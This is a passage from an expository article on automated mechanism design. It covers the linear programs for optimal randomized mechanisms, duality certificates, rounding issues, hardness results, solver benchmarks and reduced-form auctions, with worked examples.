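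$$U_i(\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \ge 0,$$

and the ex interim form requires, for every type,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \ge 0.$$

Finally, the program maximizes the expected value of the objective. For a self-interested designer, who keeps the payments, this is

$$\sum_{\theta} \gamma(\theta)\Big(\sum_{o} p(o\mid\theta)\,g(o) + \sum_{i} \pi_i(\theta)\Big),$$

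where $\gamma(\theta)$ is the probability of the profile. A benevolent designer replaces $g(o)$ with the participants' total utility and subtracts the payments instead of adding them.

In all these formulas, each unknown is multiplied only by numbers from the specification, not by other unknowns, so the program is linear. A designer can add any requirement that keeps it linear. Strict budget balance, which Conitzer and Sandholm left to future research in 2002, is the equation $\sum_i \pi_i(\theta) = 0$ at each profile. Jameson and colleagues note that one kind of fairness, equal average satisfaction across all cases, doesn't fit into an objective that scores each case separately. It can still be a constraint, since it sets two linear expressions equal. But requiring the mechanism to be deterministic restricts every probability to 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into a mixed integer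 program that can take far longer to solve.

Lotteries also weaken the meaning of "ex post". The constraint averages over the mechanism's own draw, so a participant with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 counts as better off by 5, even though half the time they end up worse off than if they had not taken part. Where payments are possible, the designer can fix this by making the payment depend on the draw. The participant would pay 15 after the good draw and receive 15 after the bad one, ending up with 5 either way. The average payment stays the same, so a risk-neutral participant's incentives do too. Without payments, the designer can give zero probability to any outcome that leaves someone worse off, though the mechanism may then do less well on the objective.

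### The theorem

The main theoretical result is that linear programming finds an optimal randomized mechanism in polynomial time for any fixed number of participants. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for two participants without payments in their 2002 paper and noted that the argument extends to any fixed number. Conitzer's chapter gives the general version, which holds with or without payments, for either form of truthfulness and either form of individual rationality.

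Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the proof only has to count the variables and constraints in this one and show that there are not too many. Let $n$ be the number of participants, $T$ the largest number of types any of them has, and $m$ the number of outcomes. The table shows the chapter's upper bounds on these counts, with their values for the divorce settlement and for an auction of one item to three bidders with ten types each, where the seller may also keep the item.

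| | Upper bound | Divorce | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probabilities | $mT^n$ | 16 | 4,000 |
| Payments | $nT^n$ | 8 | 3,000 |
| Dominant-strategy constraints | $nT^{n+1}$ | 16 | 30,000 |
| Bayes-Nash constraints | $nT^2$ | 8 | 300 |
| Ex post participation constraints | $nT^n$ | 8 | 3,000 |
| Ex interim participation constraints | $nT$ | 4 | 30 |

For fixed $n$, all of these are powers of $T$, multiplied in one case by $m$. The table's size grows exponentially in $n$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for large groups.

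Correlation between types does not change the count. If a husband with the high type is more likely to have a wife with the high type, the weights $\gamma(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)$ differ from one type to another, but they are still known numbers.

Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program does not go through the possible mechanisms one by one, and there are infinitely many of them when lotteries are allowed. The program grows exponentially with the number of participants. *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design*, by Niu, Cai and Parsons, says the algorithms Conitzer and Sandholm considered are exhaustive searches with exponential complexity, which doesn't fit the linear program. By 2011, specialists regarded the formulation as routine. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* calls finding the optimal randomized auction "merely solving a linear program" and treats the result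 as long known.

### An example with three outcomes

The 2002 paper includes an example small enough to solve by hand. Two participants face three outcomes, A, B and C. The first participant has one of two equally likely types, called mild and keen here, and the second has only one type. The designer wants to maximize expected welfare without using payments.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant, if mild | 1 | 2 | 0 |
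| First participant, if keen | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second participant | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Welfare, if the first is mild | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Welfare, if the first is keen | 8 | 2 | 4 |

A designer who knew the first participant's type would choose C for the mild type and A for the keen one, which gives an average welfare of (4 + 8)/2 = 6. This rule isn't truthful, because a mild participant would get nothing from C and could get 1 by claiming to be keen. Only the first participant has anything to report, so dominant-strategy and Bayes-Nash truthfulness are the same here.

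A deterministic rule picks one outcome for each report, so there are nine rules, and four of them are truthful. Three of these four ignore the report. Always choosing A yields 4.5, always choosing B yields 2, and always choosing C yields 4. The fourth chooses B for a mild report and A for a keen one. It yields (2 + 8)/2 = 5, which makes it the best deterministic mechanism.

For the randomized version, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C after a mild report, and $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ those after a keen report. The linear program is to maximize

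$$\tfrac12(a + 2b + 4c) + \tfrac12(8a' + 2b' + 4c')$$

subject to

$$a + 2b \;\ge\; a' + 2b' \qquad \text{(a mild participant does not gain by claiming to be keen)}$$

$$8a' + 2b' \;\ge\; 8a + 2b \qquad \text{(a keen participant does not gain by claiming to be mild)}$$

where $a+b+c = 1$, $a'+b'+c' = 1$ and no probability is negative.

If the designer gives the keen type A for certain, so that $a' = 1$, a mild participant can get 1 by lying. The lottery after a mild report must therefore be worth at least 1 to them. Outcome C is best for welfare when the participant is mild, but it is worth nothing to them, so the designer has to mix in A or B. A 50% chance of B provides the required 1 and reduces welfare by 1, since B yields 2 instead of 4. Using A instead would require choosing it with certainty and would reduce welfare by 3. The better lottery is therefore half B and half C. Welfare is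 then 3 if the participant is mild and 8 if keen, an average of 5.5. The keen type gets 8 by being honest and would get 1 by lying.

The lottery recovers half of the gap between 5 and 6. Conitzer and Sandholm also argue indirectly that lotteries must sometimes help. If lotteries never helped, the linear program, which can be solved quickly, would always find the value of the best deterministic mechanism, and finding that value is an NP-complete problem. So unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, the best lottery must beat every deterministic mechanism in some settings.

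### Proving that 5.5 is the maximum

So far we have assumed that the keen type gets A for certain, so we haven't ruled out a better mechanism. We can determine whether one exists in a few lines using *duality*, a general method for proving upper bounds on linear programs.

The mild type's truthfulness constraint says that $a + 2b - a' - 2b'$ is never negative. Adding half of this quantity to the objective therefore cannot make it smaller, so for every truthful mechanism

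$$\text{welfare} \;\le\; \tfrac12(a + 2b + 4c) + \tfrac12(8a' + 2b' + 4c') + \tfrac12(a + 2b - a' - 2b').$$

Collecting terms on the right gives

$$(1a + 2b + 2c) \;+\; (3.5a' + 0b' + 2c').$$

Since $a$, $b$ and $c$ are probabilities that sum to 1, the first bracket is a weighted average of 1, 2 and 2, so it is at most 2. The second is a weighted average of 3.5, 0 and 2, so it is at most 3.5. Therefore no truthful mechanism can yield more than 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, which the lottery above achieves.

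The same lines show that no other mechanism does equally well. A mechanism reaches 5.5 only if the first bracket equals 2, which rules out A after a mild report. The second bracket must also equal 3.5, which requires A after a keen report, and the added quantity must be zero, which requires $b$ to be one half.

The number ½ is the constraint's *multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable welfare rises as the designer loosens the constraint. If the designer allowed a mild participant to gain up to 0.1 by lying, and the participant still reported honestly, the best achievable welfare would rise by 0.05, to 5.55. The keen type's constraint has a multiplier of 0 because removing it would not change the best achievable welfare.

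Every linear program that has an optimum also has multipliers that prove it is optimal. A solver finds them along with the solution, and together they form a certificate that anyone can check. A checker puts the table of probabilities and payments into each constraint, calculates the objective, and uses the multipliers to confirm that no mechanism that satisfies the constraints can exceed it. This takes only addition and multiplication. A wrong answer would fail the check, so it doesn't matter how the solver works or whether it has bugs. But the checker has to derive the constraints from the specification independently. If the program that generated them gave the payments the wrong sign, the certificate would prove that the mechanism is optimal for the wrong problem.

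The method also detects specifications that no mechanism can satisfy. Suppose the specification demanded C for the mild type and A for the keen one. The mild type's truthfulness constraint would then be 0 ≥ 1, which is false. In larger programs the contradiction is harder to see, but some combination of the constraints always reveals it and so proves an impossibility theorem for that specification.

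Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *Automated Mechanism Design*, report that dual solutions can also certify the optimality of some mechanisms when types are continuous. For deterministic mechanisms, the linear program's multipliers still give a valid upper bound, but it may be higher than any deterministic mechanism can reach. In the example, the bound is 5.5 and the best deterministic rule yields 5. Proving that 5 is the maximum required checking the other rules.

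### Rounding and exact arithmetic

The theorem is about exact solutions, but ordinary solvers calculate with a limited number of digits and accept solutions that violate a constraint very slightly. This was true of CPLEX, the commercial package Conitzer and Sandholm used for the first implementation, described in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*. An optimal mechanism is unusually sensitive to such errors because some of its constraints, such as the one that sets the burning probability in the divorce lottery, have no slack.

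Rounding makes the published lottery rule for the divorce settlement untruthful. The rule gives the wife the painting with probability 0.43 when both spouses report low, and burns it with probability 0.45 when both report high. The exact values are 19/44 and 5/11, which give a wife of the low type an expected utility of 38/55, or about 0.691, whether she tells the truth or lies. With the rounded values, she expects 0.688 from telling the truth and 0.700 from lying.

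For many purposes, a gain of 0.012 is too small to tempt anyone to lie. But a bound on the liar's gain does not limit how much the designer can lose. If a wife of the low type always claimed to be high, expected welfare would fall by about a quarter, because the painting would sometimes be burned when an honest report would have given it to a husband who valued it highly.

The simplest fix is to round in the safe direction. If the painting burns with probability 0.46 instead of 0.45, and the other figures stay as printed, both spouses do strictly better by being honest. Expected welfare is only 0.03 lower than under the exact rule.

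If all the numbers in the specification are fractions and an optimum exists, some optimal mechanism also consists entirely of fractions, so a designer can find an exact optimum. (The 2002 paper's reason for restricting utilities to rational numbers is more technical. A real number with infinitely many digits could hide an enormous computation in the input.) The designer can usually tell from the solver's approximate answer which constraints hold with equality. Solving those as equations in exact arithmetic gives values such as 5/11, and the certificate check confirms them. If the approximate answer points to the wrong constraints, the check fails and the solver has to continue in exact arithmetic, which is slower.

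Curry and colleagues cite general procedures for repairing the small violations of Bayes-Nash truthfulness caused by discretizing continuous types. The same approach could correct rounding errors, although using fractions is simpler for a small table.

Rounding does less harm to upper bounds than to truthfulness. With a multiplier of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the argument from the example gives a bound of 5.51, which is slightly too high but still valid. With a multiplier of 0, it gives 6, the welfare a designer could achieve if they knew the types. But if payments have no upper limit, the multipliers must make every payment cancel out exactly, because otherwise the bound could be infinite.

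### What "provably correct" means

"Provably correct" is a later description of these mechanisms. In their 2002 paper, Conitzer and Sandholm promise a "nonmanipulable mechanism that is optimal with respect to some (social) objective". Phelps, Cai and colleagues come close to the later phrase in *Auctions, evolution, and multi-agent learning*, where they contrast their own experiments, which offer no formal guarantees, with Conitzer and Sandholm's attempt to create whole mechanisms "subject to absolute guarantees on their performance".

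A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, even if the specification is a bad idea. An exact solution of the linear program is correct in the same sense. It is truthful for every listed type, leaves no participant worse off for taking part, in the sense the designer chose, and achieves the best possible value of the objective. By the revelation principle, mechanisms that use several rounds, or in which participants lie predictably, cannot achieve a better value.

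"Absolute" is too strong a word to describe the objective, which is an average over the prior and the mechanism's lottery. In the three-outcome example, the optimal mechanism yields 5.5 on average, but it sometimes chooses B, which yields only 2.

The comparison with all other mechanisms also leaves out the effort of collecting everyone's type. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons point out in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* that the revelation principle ignores this effort. If the goal includes reducing it, a mechanism that collects less information may do better, even if its participants don't report truthfully. The effort is negligible for a divorcing couple with two possible types each, but a stock exchange can't wait for every trader's full preferences before each trade.

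No certificate can show that the specification fits the real situation, and other limits would remain even if it did.

#### Other equilibria

Truthfulness means that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. In the three-outcome example, a mild participant gets 1 whether they report honestly or claim to be keen. If they always claim to be keen, the mechanism always chooses A and welfare is 4.5, less than under the best deterministic rule. Raising the chance of B after a mild report from 50% to 51% prevents this by making honesty strictly better, and reduces expected welfare by only 0.01.

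When several people report, a strict preference for honesty doesn't always rule out a dishonest equilibrium. The deterministic Bayes-Nash rule for the divorce burns the painting when both spouses report high, and each spouse strictly prefers honesty if the other is honest. But if the wife always reports high, whatever her type, her husband can only burn the painting by reporting high or let her have it by reporting low, so he always reports low. She then does best by always reporting high, since she gets the painting instead of a share in the museum. Both spouses strictly prefer to stick to these reports, so this is also an equilibrium. Expected welfare is 21.6 instead of the promised 32.48, which removes the entire benefit of the threat to burn the painting. A spouse known to be stubborn could make this the more likely result.

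Dominant strategies reduce the problem without eliminating it. In Vickrey's auction, suppose Ben bids 100 and Ana bids 0. Ben gets the painting for nothing, and Ana, who values it at 70, could win only by paying 100, so neither can gain by changing their bid alone. But Ana risks nothing by bidding honestly, and she benefits if Ben's bid turns out lower than she feared. Under the burning rule, by contrast, a husband who honestly reports a high value will see the painting burned if his wife is stubborn.

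#### Collusion

The constraints don't rule out agreements to lie, which can defeat even the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, where truth-telling is a dominant strategy. In the choice between a pool and a garden, honest reports lead to the pool. Suppose Ben and Cleo agree to claim that the garden is worth 200 to each and the pool nothing. The mechanism then chooses the garden, and would still choose it if either of them were absent, so neither pays anything. Ben gains 50 instead of nothing, and Cleo gains 15 instead of 10.

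A designer could add constraints on joint lies. If two agents can share money, it is enough to require that no joint lie increases their total payoff, which is a linear inequality. If they can't, then for each joint lie at least one of them must not gain, which is not a linear condition. Either way there are many more constraints, and the best mechanism that satisfies them may be much worse than the best one without them.

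#### Whether participants can tell that honesty pays

The proof assumes that people choose the report that is best for them. People who don't understand that the honest report is best may try to outwit the mechanism, with unpredictable results. Vickrey's auction has a short explanation that works for all possible values: a bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. A computed table seldom has such an explanation. To see that honesty is no worse than lying under the divorce lottery, a low wife has to work out that both give her 38/55, and the calculation depends on her husband's probabilities as well as her own preferences.

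However, a table is easier to check than to explain. A participant can give it to an adviser, who needs only a short program to compare telling the truth with every possible lie. For a dominant-strategy mechanism, this check doesn't require the prior. The participant still has to trust the designer to apply the published table and draw the lottery fairly, because one can't tell from a single burned painting whether the probability of burning it was 45% or 90%.

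## How fast the computation grows

An optimizer finds the divorce rules almost instantly, but larger problems can be hard. Forbidding lotteries makes the search NP-complete even when only one person reports a type. When lotteries are allowed, the linear program grows exponentially with the number of participants.

### Why forbidding lotteries makes the problem hard

The proof for two participants and dominant strategies starts from *independent set*, the general form of the NP-complete dormitory problem described earlier. Conitzer and Sandholm turn any list of incompatible students into a specification whose best deterministic mechanism reveals the largest compatible group. A fast way to design deterministic mechanisms would therefore solve the dormitory problem quickly.

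Suppose there are $n$ students. Each participant's type is the name of one student, all names are equally likely, and the designer wants to maximize welfare without payments. These are the useful outcomes for each kind of type profile, with their worth to honest participants:

| Students named | Outcome | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same student | Admit | 2 | 2 |
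| | Reject | 1 | 1 |
| Two compatible students | Neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Two incompatible students | Favour the first participant | $5n^2$ | 1 |
| | Favour the second participant | 1 | $5n^2$ |

"Admit" is worth 2 to every type. Each other outcome belongs to one pair of names, and a participant who gets it by giving a false name loses $5n^2$.

Admitting a student gives a welfare of 4 instead of 2, so the designer wants to admit as many as possible. But suppose Dana and Eli are incompatible and the mechanism admits both. When one participant's type is Dana and the other's is Eli, the mechanism has to favour one of them, because the $5n^2$ payoffs are too large to give up. The other participant gets only 1, but could get "admit", which is worth 2, by naming the same student as the favoured participant does. The mechanism is therefore not truthful, so the designer can't admit both Dana and Eli.

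If the admitted students are all compatible, the designer can prevent such lies. At most one of Dana and Eli is then in the group, so at most one participant has a reason to lie, and the mechanism favours that participant. Each admitted student adds $2/n^2$ to expected welfare, so the best deterministic mechanism admits the largest compatible group.

The difficulty disappears if the mechanism tosses a fair coin to decide which participant to favour when they name incompatible students. Each then expects $(5n^2+1)/2$, far more than the 2 they could get by lying, so the mechanism can admit every student.

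For Bayes-Nash truthfulness, Conitzer and Sandholm use the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. In their specification, the second participant stays honest only if an outcome they like comes up often enough. For each item it packs, the mechanism replaces that outcome in some cases. This raises welfare in proportion to the item's value but makes honesty less attractive in proportion to its weight, and the participant's temptation to lie sets the weight limit.

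### One participant is enough

The problem can be NP-complete even with a single participant. When nobody else reports, the two forms of truthfulness are equivalent, and so are the two forms of individual rationality. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a hardness proof for one participant therefore covers all these variants.

Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for a designer who wants to maximize payments resembles a shop's pricing problem. The shop's customer may be any of 100 equally likely types. Some types want a particular product, such as a lamp, and would pay 100 for it in either black or white. The other types are collectors, each of whom would pay 101 for an item made only for them or for any item on a personal list, such as "black lamp, white chair".

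To sell to the lamp buyer, the shop has to offer a lamp in one of the two colours for at most 100. If that lamp is on a collector's list, the collector will no longer pay 101 for anything, so the shop should choose the colours so that as few lists as possible contain one of these lamps. This is *MINSAT*, the NP-complete problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy as few conditions as possible.

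Conitzer's chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* uses MINSAT to prove NP-completeness in two more cases without payments. In one, a self-interested designer cares only about the outcome. In the other, the designer maximizes welfare, and the outcome also affects a second person whose preferences everyone knows. The chapter also uses independent set to prove that, even with payments, the problem remains NP-complete for some objectives that depend only on the outcome and the participant's type.

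Some deterministic problems are easy. If the designer maximizes welfare and doesn't count payments as losses, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is optimal. A designer who cares only about the outcome and has unlimited money can choose their favourite outcome and compensate anyone who dislikes it.

In *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*, Conitzer and Sandholm found the same contrast in auctions where each bidder cares only about the best item they win. Finding the deterministic auction with the highest revenue is NP-complete, but finding the best randomized one is easy.

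### Searching over menus

A good search algorithm can often avoid most of the computation, even for an NP-complete problem. Conitzer's chapter describes one for deterministic mechanisms with a single reporting participant and no payments.

The participant can get any outcome that the mechanism ever selects by reporting a type that leads to it. These outcomes form a menu, and the mechanism is truthful exactly when each type gets one of its favourites from that menu. The designer therefore only needs to choose a menu and break ties in favour of the objective. With 20 outcomes and 30 types, there are about a million menus but around $10^{39}$ ways to assign an outcome to every type.

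*Branch and bound* searches the menus without trying them all. It includes or excludes one outcome at a time. After each decision, it calculates an upper bound on the value of any menu consistent with the decisions so far. If the bound is no higher than the value of the best menu already found, the search abandons that branch.

Let $X$ be the outcomes already included and $Y$ those already excluded. To calculate the bound, the algorithm considers, for each type, every outcome outside $Y$ that an agent of that type likes at least as much as everything in $X$. It picks the outcome with the best objective value, then averages these values over the types.

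The bound is valid because any completed menu contains all of $X$ and nothing from $Y$. Each type receives an outcome from that menu that it likes at least as much as everything in $X$, since it could have chosen any of those outcomes instead. The algorithm therefore considered that outcome, and the one it picked is at least as good for the objective. The picks serve only as an optimistic estimate, so they don't have to form a truthful mechanism.

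The earlier example with outcomes A, B and C shows how much this can save. The mild type values them at 1, 2 and 0, and the keen type at 8, 2 and 0. Welfare is 1, 2 and 4 if the participant is mild, and 8, 2 and 4 if keen.

| Decisions so far | Pick for mild | Pick for keen | Bound on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | A | 6 |
| A in | B | A | 5 |
| A and B in | B | A | 5 |
| A, B and C in | B | A | 5 (complete menu) |
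| A and B in, C out | B | A | 5 |
| A in, B out | A | A | 4.5 |
| A out | C | C | 4 |

The first complete menu yields 5. None of the remaining branches has a higher bound, so no deterministic mechanism does better than 5, and the search stops after completing one of the eight menus.

An individual rationality constraint shortens the search further, because the algorithm can abandon any branch that leaves some type with no acceptable outcome. On random instances with up to 90 types or 30 outcomes, two versions of the search were clearly faster than CPLEX 8.0. The difference was much smaller on a bartering problem in which the designer and the participant swap goods, and CPLEX seemed likely to be faster on larger instances because it exploited the problem's structure.

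The method doesn't extend directly to several participants. With more than one, each person's menu depends on what the others report, and the menus must be compatible so that everyone's choices lead to the same outcome.

### Adding participants

With lotteries, the difficulty is the size of the linear program. The next table shows how that size grows when each participant has four types and there are four outcomes. It leaves out the trivial constraints that compare a type with itself.

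| Participants | Type profiles | Outcome probabilities | Dominant-strategy constraints | Bayes-Nash constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 96 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 15,360 | 60 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,572,864 | 96 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 67,108,864 | 603,979,776 | 144 |

Conitzer and Sandholm tested the method in the early 2000s by running CPLEX on random instances. Each type's utility for each outcome was a random whole number from 0 to 99. Unless a test varied these settings, there were four participants with four types each, four outcomes, no payments and no participation constraint, and the objective was welfare. They stopped any run that took more than six hours or needed a linear program larger than 400 MB. Conitzer's chapter gives these times in seconds:

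| Participants | Deterministic, dominant strategies | Randomized, dominant strategies | Deterministic, Bayes-Nash | Randomized, Bayes-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

Forbidding lotteries slowed the computation, as the theory predicts, but requiring dominant strategies slowed it more. With five participants, finding a deterministic mechanism took 15 times as long as finding a randomized one under dominant strategies and 20 times as long under Bayes-Nash. Requiring dominant strategies instead of Bayes-Nash truthfulness multiplied the time by 68 without lotteries and by 93 with them. At these sizes, the increase from 60 to 15,360 truthfulness constraints slowed the computation more than the NP-completeness of the deterministic problem did.

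Adding types had a similar effect to adding participants. With four participants, going from four types to five raised the time for a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism from 8 seconds to more than nine minutes. Adding outcomes increased the time much less. The randomized Bayes-Nash version took only 1.56 seconds with 100 outcomes. Participation constraints made almost no difference. Maximizing payments was harder than maximizing welfare, and the deterministic dominant-strategy version hadn't finished after six hours.

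The randomized Bayes-Nash version ran fastest, so the researchers used it to test the method's limits. It took 4.39 seconds with six participants and 33.32 seconds with seven, then exceeded the memory limit with eight. The eight-participant program has only 96 truthfulness constraints, but each one averages over all 16,384 combinations of the other participants' types. Written out in full, they contain about 12.6 million coefficients.

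Random instances may be harder than real ones. An auction of two items to three bidders took 5.90 seconds to solve, while random instances with the same numbers of participants, types and outcomes averaged 14.28 seconds. According to the chapter, small problems can also involve a lot of money, as when a seller auctions two Picassos.

### What faster solvers change

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites estimates that mixed-integer solvers are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. The deterministic instance that took twelve minutes might now take less than a second, though no one seems to have published a rerun of the original instances that would test this estimate.

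Faster computation allows only a few more participants, because the time required grows exponentially with their number. Going from four participants to five multiplied the time needed to design a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism by 85. If each further participant multiplied the time by the same factor, a thousandfold speed-up would allow one or two more participants, and a millionfold speed-up about three.

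Linear programs have also become easier to solve. The eight-participant program that exceeded 400 MB would fit easily on a modern laptop. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) reports that CPLEX solved 376 of 435 standard linear programs, with an average time of about 11 seconds, including a penalty for failures. Newer methods exist for very large programs, such as the one in *PDLP* (2025), and several commercial and open-source solvers now include variants of it.

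Memory remains a limit. A thousand times more memory allows about five more participants if each has four types, because $4^5$ is 1,024. It allows only one more if each has 101 types, as in an auction with values from 0 to 100.

Auctions of several items reach these limits with very few bidders. *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks* (2018) considers a single buyer and two items. If each item has $N$ possible values, the number of variables grows like $N^2$ and the number of constraints like $N^4$, so doubling $N$ multiplies the number of constraints by sixteen.

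*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) applied Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program to an auction of three items with two bidders. On the finer grids of item values, the program had not finished after a week. With ten possible values per item, each bidder has 1,000 types, which makes a million type profiles. A neural network took about nine hours to produce an auction for the same setting, but the result was only approximately truthful.

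*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) reports that linear programming is still intractable for the grids it studies. Its method instead trains a neural network to find multipliers like those used to prove 5.5 optimal in the three-outcome example. This gives a certified upper bound on revenue without solving the linear program, but the computation still grows quickly as the grid gets finer or the number of items increases.

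### Is the method an exhaustive search?

The linear program's complexity grows exponentially as participants are added, and every known method for finding the best deterministic mechanism takes exponential time in the worst case. Niu and colleagues were therefore partly right to call the complexity exponential, but they were wrong to describe Conitzer and Sandholm's method as an exhaustive search. The linear program doesn't search exhaustively, and branch and bound can rule out most menus without examining them.

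The mistake matters little for Niu and colleagues' purpose of designing markets for many traders. With that many traders, there are too many type profiles for the full table to be practical, however efficient the solver. But part of the growth in computation comes from writing out the whole table, and some problems have a shorter description.

### Splitting the outcome into separate issues

Suppose a seller has ten items and three bidders. Each item can go to any bidder or to nobody, so there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes. The original linear program needs a probability for each outcome at every type profile.

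Conitzer's chapter shows that if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its items' values, 40 probabilities per profile are enough, one for each pairing of an item with a possible recipient. A bidder's expected value then depends only on their chance of getting each item, not on whether they get particular items together. The seller can use the solver's probabilities to draw each item's recipient separately.

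The same approach works whenever a decision consists of several issues and everyone's utility is a sum over those issues. Items that affect each other's value must belong to the same issue. For example, a flight and a hotel room may each be worthless without the other, so they form one issue. A phone and a pager form another because they partly replace each other.

The designer still has to optimize all the issues together, because a concession on one can keep people honest about another. With lotteries and a fixed number of participants, solving the shorter program takes polynomial time. Without lotteries, the problem is NP-complete even for one reporting participant with two types and two options per issue. However, the chapter gives an algorithm for cases with one participant, a fixed number of types, and an objective that doesn't depend on payments. This algorithm is fast unless the utilities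 are very large numbers.

This shrinks the list of outcomes but not the list of type profiles, so it doesn't help with large numbers of participants.

### Tracking only each bidder's average treatment

Under Bayes-Nash truthfulness, a bidder deciding whether to lie only needs to know the average result of each report. In a single-item auction with independent types, this means the chance of winning and the expected payment. A *reduced form* lists each bidder's chance of winning for each of their possible types.

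*A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) uses reduced forms to avoid listing the profiles. With ten bidders and ten types each, the full table contains 200 billion numbers. The reduced form has 100 probabilities, and the bidders' expected payments add another 100.

However, not every list of averages is possible. Suppose two bidders each independently have a high type with probability 0.2. The seller can't promise the item to every high bidder, because both may be high. At least one bidder is high with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If each high bidder wins with probability $x$, the item goes to a high bidder with probability $2 \times 0.2x = 0.4x$. This can't exceed 0.36, so $x$ is at most 0.9. The seller can achieve 0.9 by preferring a high bidder to a low one and tossing a coin when both are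 high.

The general condition has the same form. Let $\pi_i(\tau)$ be the probability that bidder $i$ wins when their type is $\tau$, and choose any set of types $S_i$ for each bidder. Then

$$\sum_i \sum_{\tau\in S_i} \Pr[t_i=\tau]\,\pi_i(\tau) \;\le\; 1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\Pr[t_i\in S_i]\bigr).$$

The left side is the probability that the item goes to a bidder whose type is in the chosen set, and the right side is the probability that at least one such bidder exists. Kim Border proved in 1991 that any reduced form satisfying these inequalities is achievable when bidders have identical type distributions and are treated identically. He and others later extended the theorem to bidders who differ.

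There are too many of these inequalities to list. For ten bidders with ten types, Border's general version has $2^{100}$ of them, and later work reduced the number to about ten billion. Cai and colleagues proved that 100 are enough to check any given reduced form. Which 100 depends on the reduced form, so the solver adds inequalities as it goes. It generates a candidate reduced form, and a short calculation checks whether the candidate violates an inequality. If it does, the solver adds that inequality and tries again.

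When there are several items and bidders' values add up across them, checking each item separately is enough, even though a bidder's chance of getting one item may depend on how much they value the others. This gives an algorithm that finds the exact revenue-maximizing auction in time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types per bidder. The seller can run the auction without a full table. For each item, the seller randomly draws a ranking of all combinations of bidder and type, and gives the item to the highest-ranked bidder present, or to nobody if "no sale" ranks above them all.

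Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2012), in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, extended this to auctions with almost any restriction on who can get what. For example, a patient can't have two appointments at the same time, and a bridge may have to be provided for everyone or for no one. Their auction converts each report into adjusted values and then chooses the allocation with the highest total, just as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism does with the reported values. A program that finds the highest-total allocation quickly can therefore also be used to find and run a nearly optimal auction.

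The algorithm finds an approximate solution within any chosen margin of the best revenue, but it takes longer for smaller margins and has a small chance of failing. The researchers call the exact version "practically unusable" because its running time grows with the number of type profiles. According to Cai and colleagues, later work by Gopalan and others found a formal barrier to useful exact versions of Border's theorem beyond single-item settings.

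With reduced forms, the computation doesn't always have to grow exponentially with the number of participants, but this holds only for Bayes-Nash truthfulness. Dominant strategies require honesty to be best against every combination of reports, which can't be checked from averages. These results also assume quasilinear utility and a correct prior.

### Many items and a single buyer

A fast algorithm for a given list of types isn't much use if the list is enormous. Suppose a seller has 30 items and one buyer, who values each item independently at one of two amounts. The seller can describe the buyer in 30 lines, but the buyer has $2^{30}$ types, or more than a billion.

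Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, proved that no algorithm can find and run the optimal auction in time polynomial in the length of the short description, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The result holds even though the buyer's values for the items add up and the seller may use lotteries. It also covers auctions in which the buyer doesn't report truthfully, so the revelation principle can't be used to avoid it.

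Small examples show why the optimal auction has no simple pattern. If a buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 2 on average. Selling them only as a bundle for 3 earns 2.25, because the buyer accepts three times out of four. But if the possible values are 0 and 1, selling them separately earns 1 and selling the bundle earns at most 0.75.

In a third example, the first item is worth 1 or 2 to the buyer and the second is worth 1 or 3. The seller earns the most by offering both items together for 4, or a lottery ticket for 2.5 that gives the buyer the first item and a 50% chance of the second. This earns 2.625 on average if the buyer chooses the more expensive option when indifferent, compared with 2.5 from selling the items separately.

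The theorem is consistent with the polynomial-time results for linear programs, because those results measure time against the full list of types. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that sellers of many items generally have to accept approximately optimal auctions. Efficient exact methods exist for some special cases, such as when the items are interchangeable in the seller's description of the buyer.

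## Mechanisms the method has found

Solvers in the early 2000s could handle only small problems, but economists had not solved all of these by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm reported their first results in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, and Conitzer's chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* gives the details.

### Myerson's auction again

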